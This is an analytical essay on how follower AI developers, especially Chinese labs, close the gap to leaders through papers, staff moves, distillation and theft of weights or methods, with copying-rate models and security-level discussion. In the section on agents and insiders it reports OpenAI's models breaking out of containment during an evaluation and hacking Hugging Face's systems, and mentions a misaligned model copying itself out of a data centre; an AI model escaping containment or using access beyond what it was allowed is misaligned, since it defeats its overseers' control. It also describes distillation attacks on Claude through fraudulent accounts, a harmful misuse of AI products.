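If quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute does its own research at about a third of the leader's speed. Yet the best Chinese models have stayed five to eight months behind the American frontier since May 2025, so they have advanced about as fast as the leading models. Good engineering may explain some of this extra speed, but most of it probably comes from the leaders' papers, product launches, former employees and model outputs. Theft of a model's files is a separate problem, because it can give the follower the leader's whole capability at once.

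### Papers, launches and people

When a leader publishes a method, followers can skip the failed experiments that came before it. Even a partial description can be enough for them to copy the method. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little public information was available.

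Rivals also learn from a launch even when the company publishes no details. Before the launch, they don't know whether an idea justifies an expensive training run. Once they know it worked for somebody, they put more people and chips on it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after Roger Bannister did it first. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months.

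This kind of copying doesn't replace research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't learn what works just from the leaders' products.

Researchers who change employers take their knowledge of which ideas worked with them. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. For example, people have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but others move to the richest companies, which pay more. People also share knowledge without changing jobs. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, describes a Silicon Valley custom of going home and chatting with friends about the technical secrets of one's models. Chinese companies share more deliberately, building on methods that their peers publish, and he thinks this lets a breakthrough spread faster among them.

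A developer can take another developer's open-weight model and train it further. Since the leaders' best models are closed, open-weight models mostly help followers copy one another, though they also help leaders copy followers. Researchers in the US and China used to build on Meta's Llama and now build on Alibaba's Qwen. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a newspaper report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

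### Distillation

To distil a rival's model, a follower sends it a very large number of prompts and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Answers that include the reasoning are more useful, because the follower's model can learn the steps as well as the result. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users partly for this reason.

Epoch AI studied versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that developers had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its outputs. The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on a set of graduate-level science questions, and at least a hundred times less on a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that, across a broad range of tests, distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed several-fold.

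Distilling a leader's model doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But the student model must be fairly large to come close to the original. R1 uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token it produces and scores 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. Distilled models with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters score 72.6, 55.5 and 28.9 per cent respectively. A follower therefore needs chips to copy as well as to do research, and export controls on chips may slow both.

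Distillation may also matter less than it used to. Lambert credits it with much of the open models' catching up, but points out that developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. A follower can distil the results of that training, but to improve further it has to build its own tasks and pay for its own model's attempts.

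### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

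Anthropic made much larger claims in September. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million over the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic alleges that Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and that Alibaba used the records to train three versions of Qwen. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek diverted some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies.

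Two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

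Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The Chinese government rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a reply to the first accusation against Alibaba, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He calls distillation a standard way to compress models and the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, and Anthropic later listed SenseTime among the companies it accuses. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, which companies routinely use on their own models, but it objects to companies using it on other developers' models without permission.

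IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data that would let outsiders check the accusations. The accusers also have a commercial interest in being believed. Even if every figure is right, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the follower's model improved.

The effect of Anthropic's new safeguards may turn out to be better evidence. Anthropic says early results show that they cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. If distilling Claude accounted for much of the followers' progress, their models should fall further behind within a few months. But followers may have switched to other models, which would weaken the test. The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra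 to train their latest models. Followers can also buy logs of conversations that other people had with a model through legitimate accounts. One company's safeguards may therefore do little to slow copying while another company's model near the frontier is easier to access.

### The copying equation

The dates when Chinese models matched American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index give a rough idea of how much faster a follower can move than a leader. American developers took about 21 months to get from GPT-4 to o1. Chinese developers made the same gain in 12 months, which is 1.7 times as fast. The Americans then took eleven and a half months to get from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, and the Chinese took about 12. So the Chinese developers progressed much faster than the Americans when they were 14 months behind, but no faster once they were five or six months behind. Cloutier and colleagues point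 out that part of the early difference arose because OpenAI spent the time after GPT-4 making it cheaper and faster rather than smarter. But the same pattern would also appear if followers copy a share of whatever gap remains.

Gan writes this as an equation. If *A* is the leader's capability and *B* the follower's,

d*B*/d*t* = own research + δ × (*A* − *B*)

The copying rate δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. If δ is 0.1 and the gap is 20 points, copying adds 2 points in a month. If the gap is 5 points, copying adds half a point, and if there is no gap, it adds nothing.

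Suppose the leader advances at a steady speed *v* and the follower's own research moves it at speed *a*. Each month the leader adds *v* to the gap, while the follower takes away *a* by research and δ times the gap by copying. The gap stops changing when these balance, at

gap = (*v* − *a*)/δ

With *v* = 2 points a month, *a* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the gap settles at 15 points, or seven and a half months of the leader's progress. Any other gap moves towards 15, covering half the remaining distance about every seven months. The follower can't overtake as long as the leader progresses faster than the follower would through its own research alone.

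The time lead is the gap divided by the leader's speed, or (1 − *a*/*v*)/δ. An analyst can use this formula to estimate δ from a measured lag. If the lag is steady at six months and the follower's own research runs at 0.32 of the leader's speed, as it would with a tenth of the compute, δ is 0.68/6, or about 11 per cent a month. If the follower did no research of its own, δ would be 17 per cent.

Gan uses a different method and gets 10.6 per cent a month, the value that reproduces two figures from the AI Futures Project, a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time. The agreement with 11 per cent is partly luck, because Gan's follower does only as much research as it could with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, far less than the tenth assumed above. In Gan's model, copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, but this share depends heavily on the lag. A simpler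 version of the calculation gives 94 per cent for a four-month lag, 80 per cent for six months and 58 per cent for eight months. Gan describes the share as implied by the model, not directly measured.

### Copying a share of what?

The equation so far assumes that the leader's capability grows by a fixed amount in each period. If it grows by a fixed percentage instead, the result depends on whether the follower closes a share of the raw gap or a share of the gap in logarithms.

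If a follower does no research of its own, its raw capability *B* rises by δ(*A* − *B*) a month, where *A* is the leader's raw capability. Its growth rate is therefore δ(*A*/*B* − 1). The ratio *A*/*B* holds steady when this equals the leader's growth rate *g*, which happens when *A*/*B* = 1 + *g*/δ. If δ is 0.1 and the leader grows at 5 per cent a month (compounding continuously), the leader ends up 1.5 times as capable as the follower, and it was at the follower's present level 8.1 months ago. If the leader grows at 50 per cent a month, the ratio is 6 and the time lead is only 3.6 months.

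Now suppose the follower closes a tenth of the gap in logarithms each month. A follower ten doublings behind gains one doubling a month from copying, and a follower one doubling behind gains a tenth of a doubling. On a logarithmic scale, a leader growing at a fixed percentage rises at a steady rate *g*, so the gap settles at *g*/δ, as in the steady case. The time lead is 1/δ, or ten months, however fast the leader grows. The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's is e^(*g*/δ), which rises from 1.6 when the leader grows 5 per cent a month to 148 when it grows 50 per cent.

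| Leader's growth per month | Time lead, raw gap | Ratio, raw gap | Time lead, logarithmic gap | Ratio, logarithmic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.1 months | 1.5 | 10 months | 1.6 |
| 20% | 5.5 months | 3 | 10 months | 7.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 months | 6 | 10 months | 148 |

The gap takes time to settle at these values, and a takeoff may be over before it does. If the leader's growth jumped from 5 to 50 per cent a month in a single day, the ratio in the logarithmic case would be only about 38 a year later. In the raw case it would be 5.5 after six months, close to its limit of 6.

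At today's speeds both rules can fit the same lag. If the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, a six-month lag implies a δ of about 9 per cent under the raw rule and 17 per cent under the logarithmic one. If growth then became ten times as fast, the lead would eventually be 1.6 months, with a ratio of 23, under the raw rule, and six months, with a ratio of 100,000, under the logarithmic one. Someone who expects copying to keep a takeoff competitive is in effect relying on the raw rule. Gan's equation doesn't show which rule is right, because it applies to an index that runs from 0 to 1 between two milestones, and nobody knows how many doublings of anything a step on that index represents.

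We can't yet tell from past lags whether the raw or the logarithmic rule is the better guide. Under the raw rule, the lag in months should shrink as the frontier speeds up. The leading companies have been releasing models more often. Cloutier and colleagues count an average of 213 days between releases in the first of their three eras, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Their finding that the catch-up time halves in each era would fit the raw rule, while the steady lag on the Epoch index would fit the logarithmic one. But even under the raw rule, raising growth from 5 to 20 per cent a month shortens the lag by less than three months, which is no more than the scatter in the measurements. If the frontier sped up much more, we could quickly tell the two rules apart. If the leaders' progress became three or four times faster and the lag stayed at six months, the logarithmic rule would be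 the better guide.

A distillation experiment could answer this sooner. Researchers could train copies of one student model on the outputs of several teachers, each much stronger than the last, and see whether the student's gain grows in proportion to the teacher's advantage over it or only to the logarithm of that advantage. The student would have to start well below the best performance its size allows, or the test would measure that limit instead.

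The raw rule is implausible for very large gaps. With δ at 0.1, a follower that trailed by a factor of 100 would become about ten times as capable in its first month, although a frontier training run alone takes about three months. The logarithmic rule could make the follower catch up too slowly when a single idea accounts for most of the gap, since a follower that learns the idea can skip the steps in between. The two rules give similar results for small gaps. For large gaps, the logarithmic rule seems safer, and the raw rule gives an estimate of how low the ratio could be.

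### Using the leader's AI to build the next one

Research feedback might not protect a leader at all. Suppose a leader uses its sixth model to do the research for its seventh, and its seventh to do the same for its eighth, then sells access to the eighth. A follower could use the eighth to build a ninth without paying to develop the seventh or eighth. If the follower finishes its ninth model before the leader does, it takes the lead.

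Followers may already be using leaders' models for AI research. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and advance its research on model architecture, in addition to distilling it. Price is unlikely to stop followers from doing this. Claude Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Exame, and an AI agent produces about half a million on a research task of up to eight hours, so the output costs about $25 per task. Running ten thousand such tasks a day would cost $250,000, excluding input tokens.

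A follower that rents the leader's newest model can use it to speed up research without waiting until its own AI is good enough, which shortens the lead measured in months. Overtaking the leader is harder, because the leader has the same model and had it before its customers did. A follower with a tenth of the chips can run far fewer experiments, even with identical AI researchers. Renting a model also doesn't reveal its training recipe, so the follower has to rediscover how to reach that model's level before it can build something better. Renting is most likely to help a follower overtake the leader if the follower has as much compute and trails only in methods.

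Contract terms are a weak defence against distillation. OpenAI's agreement generally forbids customers from using outputs to develop competing models, but fraudulent accounts are hard to keep out, and Anthropic is still asking Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal. The more common reply to the fast-follower argument is that leaders will keep their best models to themselves. They could use the strongest general model internally and sell a weaker one, or sell narrow tools and finished products that are no use for AI research. They might do this even without a rival, because AI researchers need a lot of chips and serving customers uses chips that could go to research.

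In the copying equation, if followers can copy a model only *w* months after the leader has it, the time lead grows by exactly *w* months under either rule. A four-month delay would extend the ten-month lead in the logarithmic case to 14 months, and at 50 per cent growth a month it would raise the ratio from 148 to about 1,100. If only half of all copying depends on access to the model and the rest happens through papers and people, the same four-month delay adds two months under the logarithmic rule.

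Renting the leader's AI helps a fast follower only if the leader's release delay is shorter than its time lead. A follower six months behind gains nothing from renting a model that the leader has held back for six months, because its own is already as good. If the delay is four months, it can rent AI two months ahead of its own. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if the model finished training in mid-February, 114 days passed before Anthropic released Claude Fable, so the delay was shorter than China's measured lag. It was longer than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, which were level, so withholding a model for that long could matter more between those two companies.

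In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic says that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop both the evasion of chip controls and distillation attacks. Under the logarithmic rule with steady growth, the time lead changes each month by 1 − κ − δ × lead, where κ is the follower's relative research speed and δ is the copying rate. If the lead is six months in May 2026, κ is 0.32 and δ is 11 per cent, halving copying at once would extend the lead to only ten months by January 2028. Reaching 12 months by that date would require cutting copying by about two-thirds. With no copying, the lead would be just under 20 months, and reaching 24 would also require the follower's own research to slow to a tenth of the leader's speed. Anthropic's lower figure is therefore possible if distillation accounts for most copying.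 The upper figure would require much tighter limits on chips, and the follower would also have to stop gaining from papers, launches and staff moves.

### Laboratories that learn from one another

In Gan's equation, knowledge flows only from the leader to the follower. When it flows both ways, it can also change how fast the leader moves. Burtsev models a group of unequal developers with a matrix that contains each developer's own reproduction number and, for each rival, a number measuring how much that rival's improvements help the developer. The group's reproduction number is the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which improvements circulating through the group eventually multiply in each round. If it is above 1, the group accelerates itself, even if every member's own number is below 1.

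A pair of developers is self-accelerating if the product of the two transfers between them is larger than (1 − the leader's own number) × (1 − the follower's own number). Suppose the leader's number is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the follower gets 0.6 from the leader and the leader gets 0.2 back, the product of the transfers is 0.12, just past the threshold. If the leader gets nothing back, that product is zero however much the follower copies, so a follower that only copies can shorten the lead but can't make the field self-accelerating.

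Leaders also learn from others' work by reading the academic literature, and they can study open-weight models closely. Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers help companies with little compute much more than they help those with a lot.

Burtsev simulates three networks, starting from the weakly supercritical scenario, in which a single developer needs 12.9 years to reach AGI. In the closed network, the leading laboratory's own number is exactly 1 and transfer between laboratories is weak. In the open network, every laboratory's own number is below 1 but transfer is strong. In the third network, rival blocs put in more effort but learn from each other slowly and unevenly, and the group's number is about 1.15.

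| Network | Research effort | Feedback delay | First AGI | First ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 16.5 years | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 12.6 years | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 years | 13.4 years | 4.5 |

The open network reaches ASI about four years before the closed one, even though it has a fifth less research effort and a longer delay. Burtsev chose these parameters to illustrate the mechanisms, and other values could change the order of the results. In the closed network, the laboratories' capabilities drift apart as small differences in their own numbers accumulate over successive cycles. A leader that shuts down exchange could therefore keep more of its lead but reach any given level later than it would have with its rivals' help.

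## Theft of models and methods, and whether better AI prevents it

Copying shortens a lead gradually, but stealing a model's weights can shorten it in a day. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. If a follower steals a model the leader has had for *m* months and takes *d* more months to get it working, the time lead on the day it works is *m* + *d* months. This is true however far behind the follower was before the theft, provided the stolen model is better than the follower's own.

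A follower that steals a method gets no new model to run. It has to build the method into its next model, but can then use it in every later one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who got hold of this method before publication could have used it to make every later model much more useful.

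In the copying equation, a steady supply of stolen methods raises the copying rate δ. When δ is 11 per cent a month and the follower's own research runs at 0.32 of the leader's speed, the lead settles at about six months. If stolen methods raised δ to 16 per cent, the lead would settle at a little over four months, and about half of that change would happen in the first four months. A single theft of documents would raise δ only until the methods became obsolete or others discovered them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that could take weeks for some methods and years for others.

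### What a thief still lacks

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model and many more to train a better one. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks from July 2026 in which Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total, so if DeepSeek stole the system, it could run it at only about an eighth of that scale, even using all its chips.

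Stolen weights reveal some of the methods behind a model, but not the failed experiments or the data and code used to build it. The thief can train the stolen model further and train its own models on the stolen model's outputs, including the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. To build anything better, the thief still has to do its own research, while the leader is already working on the next version.

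A stolen method is worth even less to someone without chips, data and skilled engineers, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such a thief could sell it to someone who has them.

### A six-month lead cut to two

Suppose the leader is six months ahead. The follower steals a model that the leader finished a month ago and takes a month to get it running, which cuts the lead to two months. The follower then researches at half the leader's speed (κ = 0.5). If quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute would work at this speed.

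Each month the follower makes progress that took the leader half a month, so the lead grows by half a month. Eight months after the theft, the lead is back to six months, but without the theft it would have been ten. The follower is still four months closer to the leader as a result, and it would have needed eight months of its own research to match those four months of the leader's progress.

The lead recovers more slowly if the follower also copies. Without any theft, a copying rate of 8.3 per cent a month would have kept the lead at six months. The table gives the time lead in months, counting from the day the stolen model works.

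| Case | Day 0 | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, no copying | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Theft, no copying | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| No theft, copying | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Theft, copying | 2 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The assumption that a follower works at half the leader's speed may be generous. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, although AI Futures Project's figure is only five times. With a sixteenth of the compute, the follower would work at a quarter of the leader's speed, and without copying, the lead would return to six months in a little over five months.

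If the thief can keep stealing, the lead doesn't recover. Suppose the leader finishes a new model every four months and the thief has each one working two months later. If the thief's own research moves at half the leader's speed, the lead would swing between two and four months.

Aschenbrenner described a worse case in *Situational Awareness*, in which China steals an automated AI researcher, takes fewer precautions than the United States and gets through the takeoff faster. If the thief worked 1.5 times as fast as the leader, it would close a two-month lead in four months. A thief with a quarter of the leader's compute could work that fast only if precautions slowed the leader by two-thirds. A state with nearly as much compute as the leader could reach that speed with a much smaller difference in precautions.

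### How well developers guard their secrets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), another RAND report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, proposed the scale usually used to rate developers' security. Its five levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at level 3 can withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 5 is meant to protect a developer that the most capable states have made a top-priority target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of requirements for that level, came out in 2026.

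Developers don't publish their security levels. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on level 5, estimated informally in the talk *Security* that most frontier developers had nearly finished level 2 and were moving to level 3. A few were starting on parts of level 4, and some were much further behind. The estimate is from May 2025, and security may have improved since. If it was right, a state that made a real effort could probably have stolen a frontier model at the time.

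Methods are harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. An important idea may be short enough to leak in a casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. Their report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, meaning that each employee learns only what the job requires. Its two highest security levels also call for isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work.

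Such measures slow the leader's research. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation common in government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. If strict security slows the leader by a tenth, the leader loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. The security is then worthwhile if it prevents a four-month loss, like the one in the example, more often than about once every three years.

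The American government has become more involved in protecting AI models. In June 2026, President Trump told national security agencies in a memorandum to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

### Known cases in 2025 and 2026

The clearest confirmed theft is of methods. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*. He took more than two thousand pages about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its models. In an application to a Chinese government programme, he claimed that his company would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

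Other cases are still allegations. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) quotes xAI's own estimate that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work.

In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room where staff discussed confidential research, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly taken or accessed weights, source code or customer data. His lawyer, quoted in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, noted that the charge concerns recording, not theft of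 secrets or work for a foreign government.

None of these three cases involves the weights of a frontier model. That is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the victim might not know.

Attackers seem to be getting more interested in AI models and research. In February Google (2026) said it had not observed state-backed hacking groups directly attacking frontier models, though private companies often tried to extract models' abilities through their outputs. By September, Google reported that state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models between April and June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. It described thefts of models and source code from healthcare, government and media organisations, SecurityBrief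 US reported. The American agencies' accusations against Chinese companies that month concerned distillation, not stolen weights.

### The argument that a lead protects itself

Some people who expect a fast takeoff think theft will soon stop mattering. They argue that as AI takes over the research, fewer people will understand the methods, and rivals won't be able to recruit the AI agents as spies. The leader's AI would also find and fix flaws in its own networks before a weaker AI could exploit them. A longer lead would therefore strengthen the leader's defences, making it harder for rivals to catch up through theft.

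Human spying would also be too slow. Suppose a spy's report takes three months to become a working method. If the leader is progressing ten times as fast as today, the method will by then be behind by what would take 30 months at today's pace. The lead in calendar time could still be as short as three months.

Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its paper on competition with China, but there the protection depends on already having a long lead. In its favourable scenario for 2028, the United States and its allies have that lead and use advanced AI to close security gaps in their networks, which protects their models and other secrets. In its other scenario, China is only a few months behind, and the democracies get no security advantage from AI even though they developed it first.

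The best evidence that AI can help defenders comes from the browser Firefox. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, its developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. This shows that a strong model can help repair one large program quickly, but not that it makes a whole company harder to steal from. An attacker with the same model could also use it to find flaws.

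In May, Google reported the first tool it believed criminals had developed with AI to exploit an unknown software flaw. Google's researchers discovered the tool first, which may have prevented its wide use. One of the company's analysts described the event as a moment that security experts had warned about for years (O'Brien, 2026). The defenders succeeded in this case, but the attackers had no frontier AI developer of their own.

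### Agents, insiders, products and rivals' AI

Replacing people with AI agents leaves fewer people who can leak, but a developer might run millions of agents, and they have to see code and results to do the research. Thiergart wants developers to treat AI systems as a new kind of insider threat, since a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of the data centre. In July 2026, Transformer reported, OpenAI's models broke out of containment during an internal evaluation and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although the target was another company, the incident showed that a leading developer couldn't reliably contain its own agents. Unlike with people, however, a developer can limit what each copy of an agent sees and delete the copy afterwards.

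The number of insiders worth recruiting as spies was probably still rising in 2026, though the argument predicts that it will fall later. The leading companies have added thousands of employees, according to Mint. OpenAI tells its employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe their whiteboards in case cleaners are working for a spy.

The recorder at OpenAI is evidence both for and against the idea that better AI prevents theft. Employees found the device about two days after it was planted. The company then used its own models to work out what it was and who had planted it, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that an account linked to the engineer's spouse had asked a chatbot about building and hiding such a device.

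Competitors can learn from the products a leading developer sells, even if its networks are secure. If its AI designs better robots or chips, buyers can take them apart to see how they work, and the developer loses revenue if it withholds them. Outsiders can also see some AI methods without breaking into the developer's network, as they could with the idea of a reasoning model.

A rival can use its own AI to understand the leader's new products faster. Engineers working without AI might need months, and by then the leader would have replaced the product. AI six months behind the leader's could shorten that time, though in a steep takeoff it might be much weaker than the leader's. Rivals can also use AI for hacking. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that suspected Chinese spies ran an open-weight model on their victims' computers. In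 *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources in particular.

The more of a follower's progress comes from theft, the more perfect security would lengthen the lead. In the example where δ is 11 per cent a month and κ is 0.32, ending all theft would lengthen the lead from about six months to just under eight if theft supplied a fifth of the copying rate, and to about twelve if it supplied half. Nobody has measured theft's actual share, but papers, product launches, staff moves and distillation explain a lot of the catching up, so a fifth seems more likely than half for today's lead.

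A single theft of weights could matter more than this average suggests if it happened soon after a developer built a model that can do AI research on its own. The model would be worth stealing immediately, but it would need time to find and fix the weaknesses in the developer's networks, and longer to replace the people who know the developer's secrets. Until then, the developer would have to rely on the security it had already built.

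## Whether a new method resets the race or favours those ahead

Copying and theft bring a follower closer to the leader but rarely put it in front. A follower has a better chance of overtaking when there is a paradigm change and the leader is slow to adopt the new method. A paradigm change is a new way of building AI systems that makes part of the old know-how worthless. The transformer was a paradigm change because engineers had spent years learning to tune recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, and soon had little use for that skill. A trick that makes an existing kind of training 10 per cent cheaper is not a paradigm change, because everything else the engineers know still applies.

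AI has had about four such changes in method since 2017. The lead passed from one company to another in roughly half of them, but never from the United States to China.

### Old skills and new ones

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson proposed the standard distinction in 1986, after studying airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers. A competence-enhancing innovation builds on skills established firms already have, so it strengthens their position. A competence-destroying one makes those skills nearly useless, so newcomers enter and the ranking changes. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, the data supported the theory. But the airlines had no competence-destroying change, so the evidence on that half of the theory comes from only two industries.

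Established firms can fall behind even when they spend heavily on the new technology. Henderson studied the makers of photolithographic alignment equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips. According to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, she found that established firms invested in radical innovations, but because their abilities suited the older machines, they got less out of these investments than newcomers did.

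Whether a firm can get the new skills also matters. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two upheavals in anticancer drug discovery, argues that obsolete skills alone don't explain which firms fall behind in research. In AI, the new skills are fairly easy to get, since researchers change employers and rivals can work out a method from a product. A leader may therefore stay ahead even if much of its know-how becomes obsolete.

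### Does a leader want the new method?

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason for leaders to be slow to pursue a new method. Suppose a firm earns 60 a year from its present product and would earn 100 with a new method. The method is worth only 40 a year to that firm, because it replaces income the firm already has, but it is worth the full 100 to a newcomer.

Arrow assumed that the established firm faced no threat from rivals. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. Suppose a newcomer will get the method if the leader doesn't, and that the newcomer would then earn 50 and the leader 20. The leader would earn 100 if it got the method first, so it loses 80 by being second, while the newcomer gains only 50 by being first. The leader should therefore spend more. The same holds whenever one seller earns more than two competing sellers earn together. But Gilbert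 and Newbery assumed that spending reliably produces the invention. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, made the outcome of research uncertain and found the opposite: the established firm invests less than the challenger and wins less than half the time. It has less reason to hurry because it keeps earning its current 60 until somebody succeeds.

Evidence from the disk-drive industry favours Arrow. In a 2013 draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami used data on manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to find out why established firms adopted new drives later than newcomers. The established firms had much lower costs and strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals, but Igami attributes at least 51 per cent of the delay to their reluctance to compete with their own products.

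This reluctance is probably weaker in AI, because the leading companies replace their own best models every couple of months and so have little to protect. New methods have also produced better products, not just cheaper ones. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that Arrow's ranking can be reversed for a new product. In its model, a firm that sells both the old and new products has more reason to innovate than a firm facing a rival that sells the old one, if the new product is of higher quality.

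### How countries have leapfrogged one another

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, explain why a country can fail to adopt a new technology even if every firm in it acts sensibly. Firms learn by producing, and what they learn spreads to other firms in the same country but not abroad. Suppose the leading country's workers produce 100 units each with the old technology and earn twice as much as workers in the follower country. A new technology starts at 60 units per worker and will reach 200 with experience. No firm in the leading country will switch, because its output per worker would fall from 100 to 60. A firm in the follower country can switch at a profit, since it gets 60 per cent of the leader's output for half the wage. The follower then gains experience in the better technology and overtakes the leader.

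Their example is the Netherlands, which was rich from shipping, banking and trade and left cotton spinning to the poorer English. In 1700 income per head was 440 dollars in the Netherlands and 288 in Britain, at 1970 American prices. By 1820 Dutch income had fallen to 400 dollars and British income had risen to 454.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for leapfrogging. The leader's wages must be much higher than the follower's, the new technology must at first look worse to experienced producers, experience with the old technology must be of little help with the new one, and the new technology must eventually prove much better. A new AI method can meet the last three. The wage condition fits badly, because compute is the larger cost and a follower can't usually get chips more cheaply than the leader. An AI company also keeps much of what it learns, so it can afford to lose money on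 a promising method for a year, whereas a firm in the model would be paying for lessons that its neighbours get free.

### What happened in AI

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017 for translation. Google was a leader in translation and had moved its own service to recurrent networks nine months earlier. Google used the new design mainly for reading text, for example to understand search queries, while OpenAI used it to write text. OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in May 2020, was about ten times the size of the largest earlier published language model and ended Google's lead in language models, which had lasted about three years.

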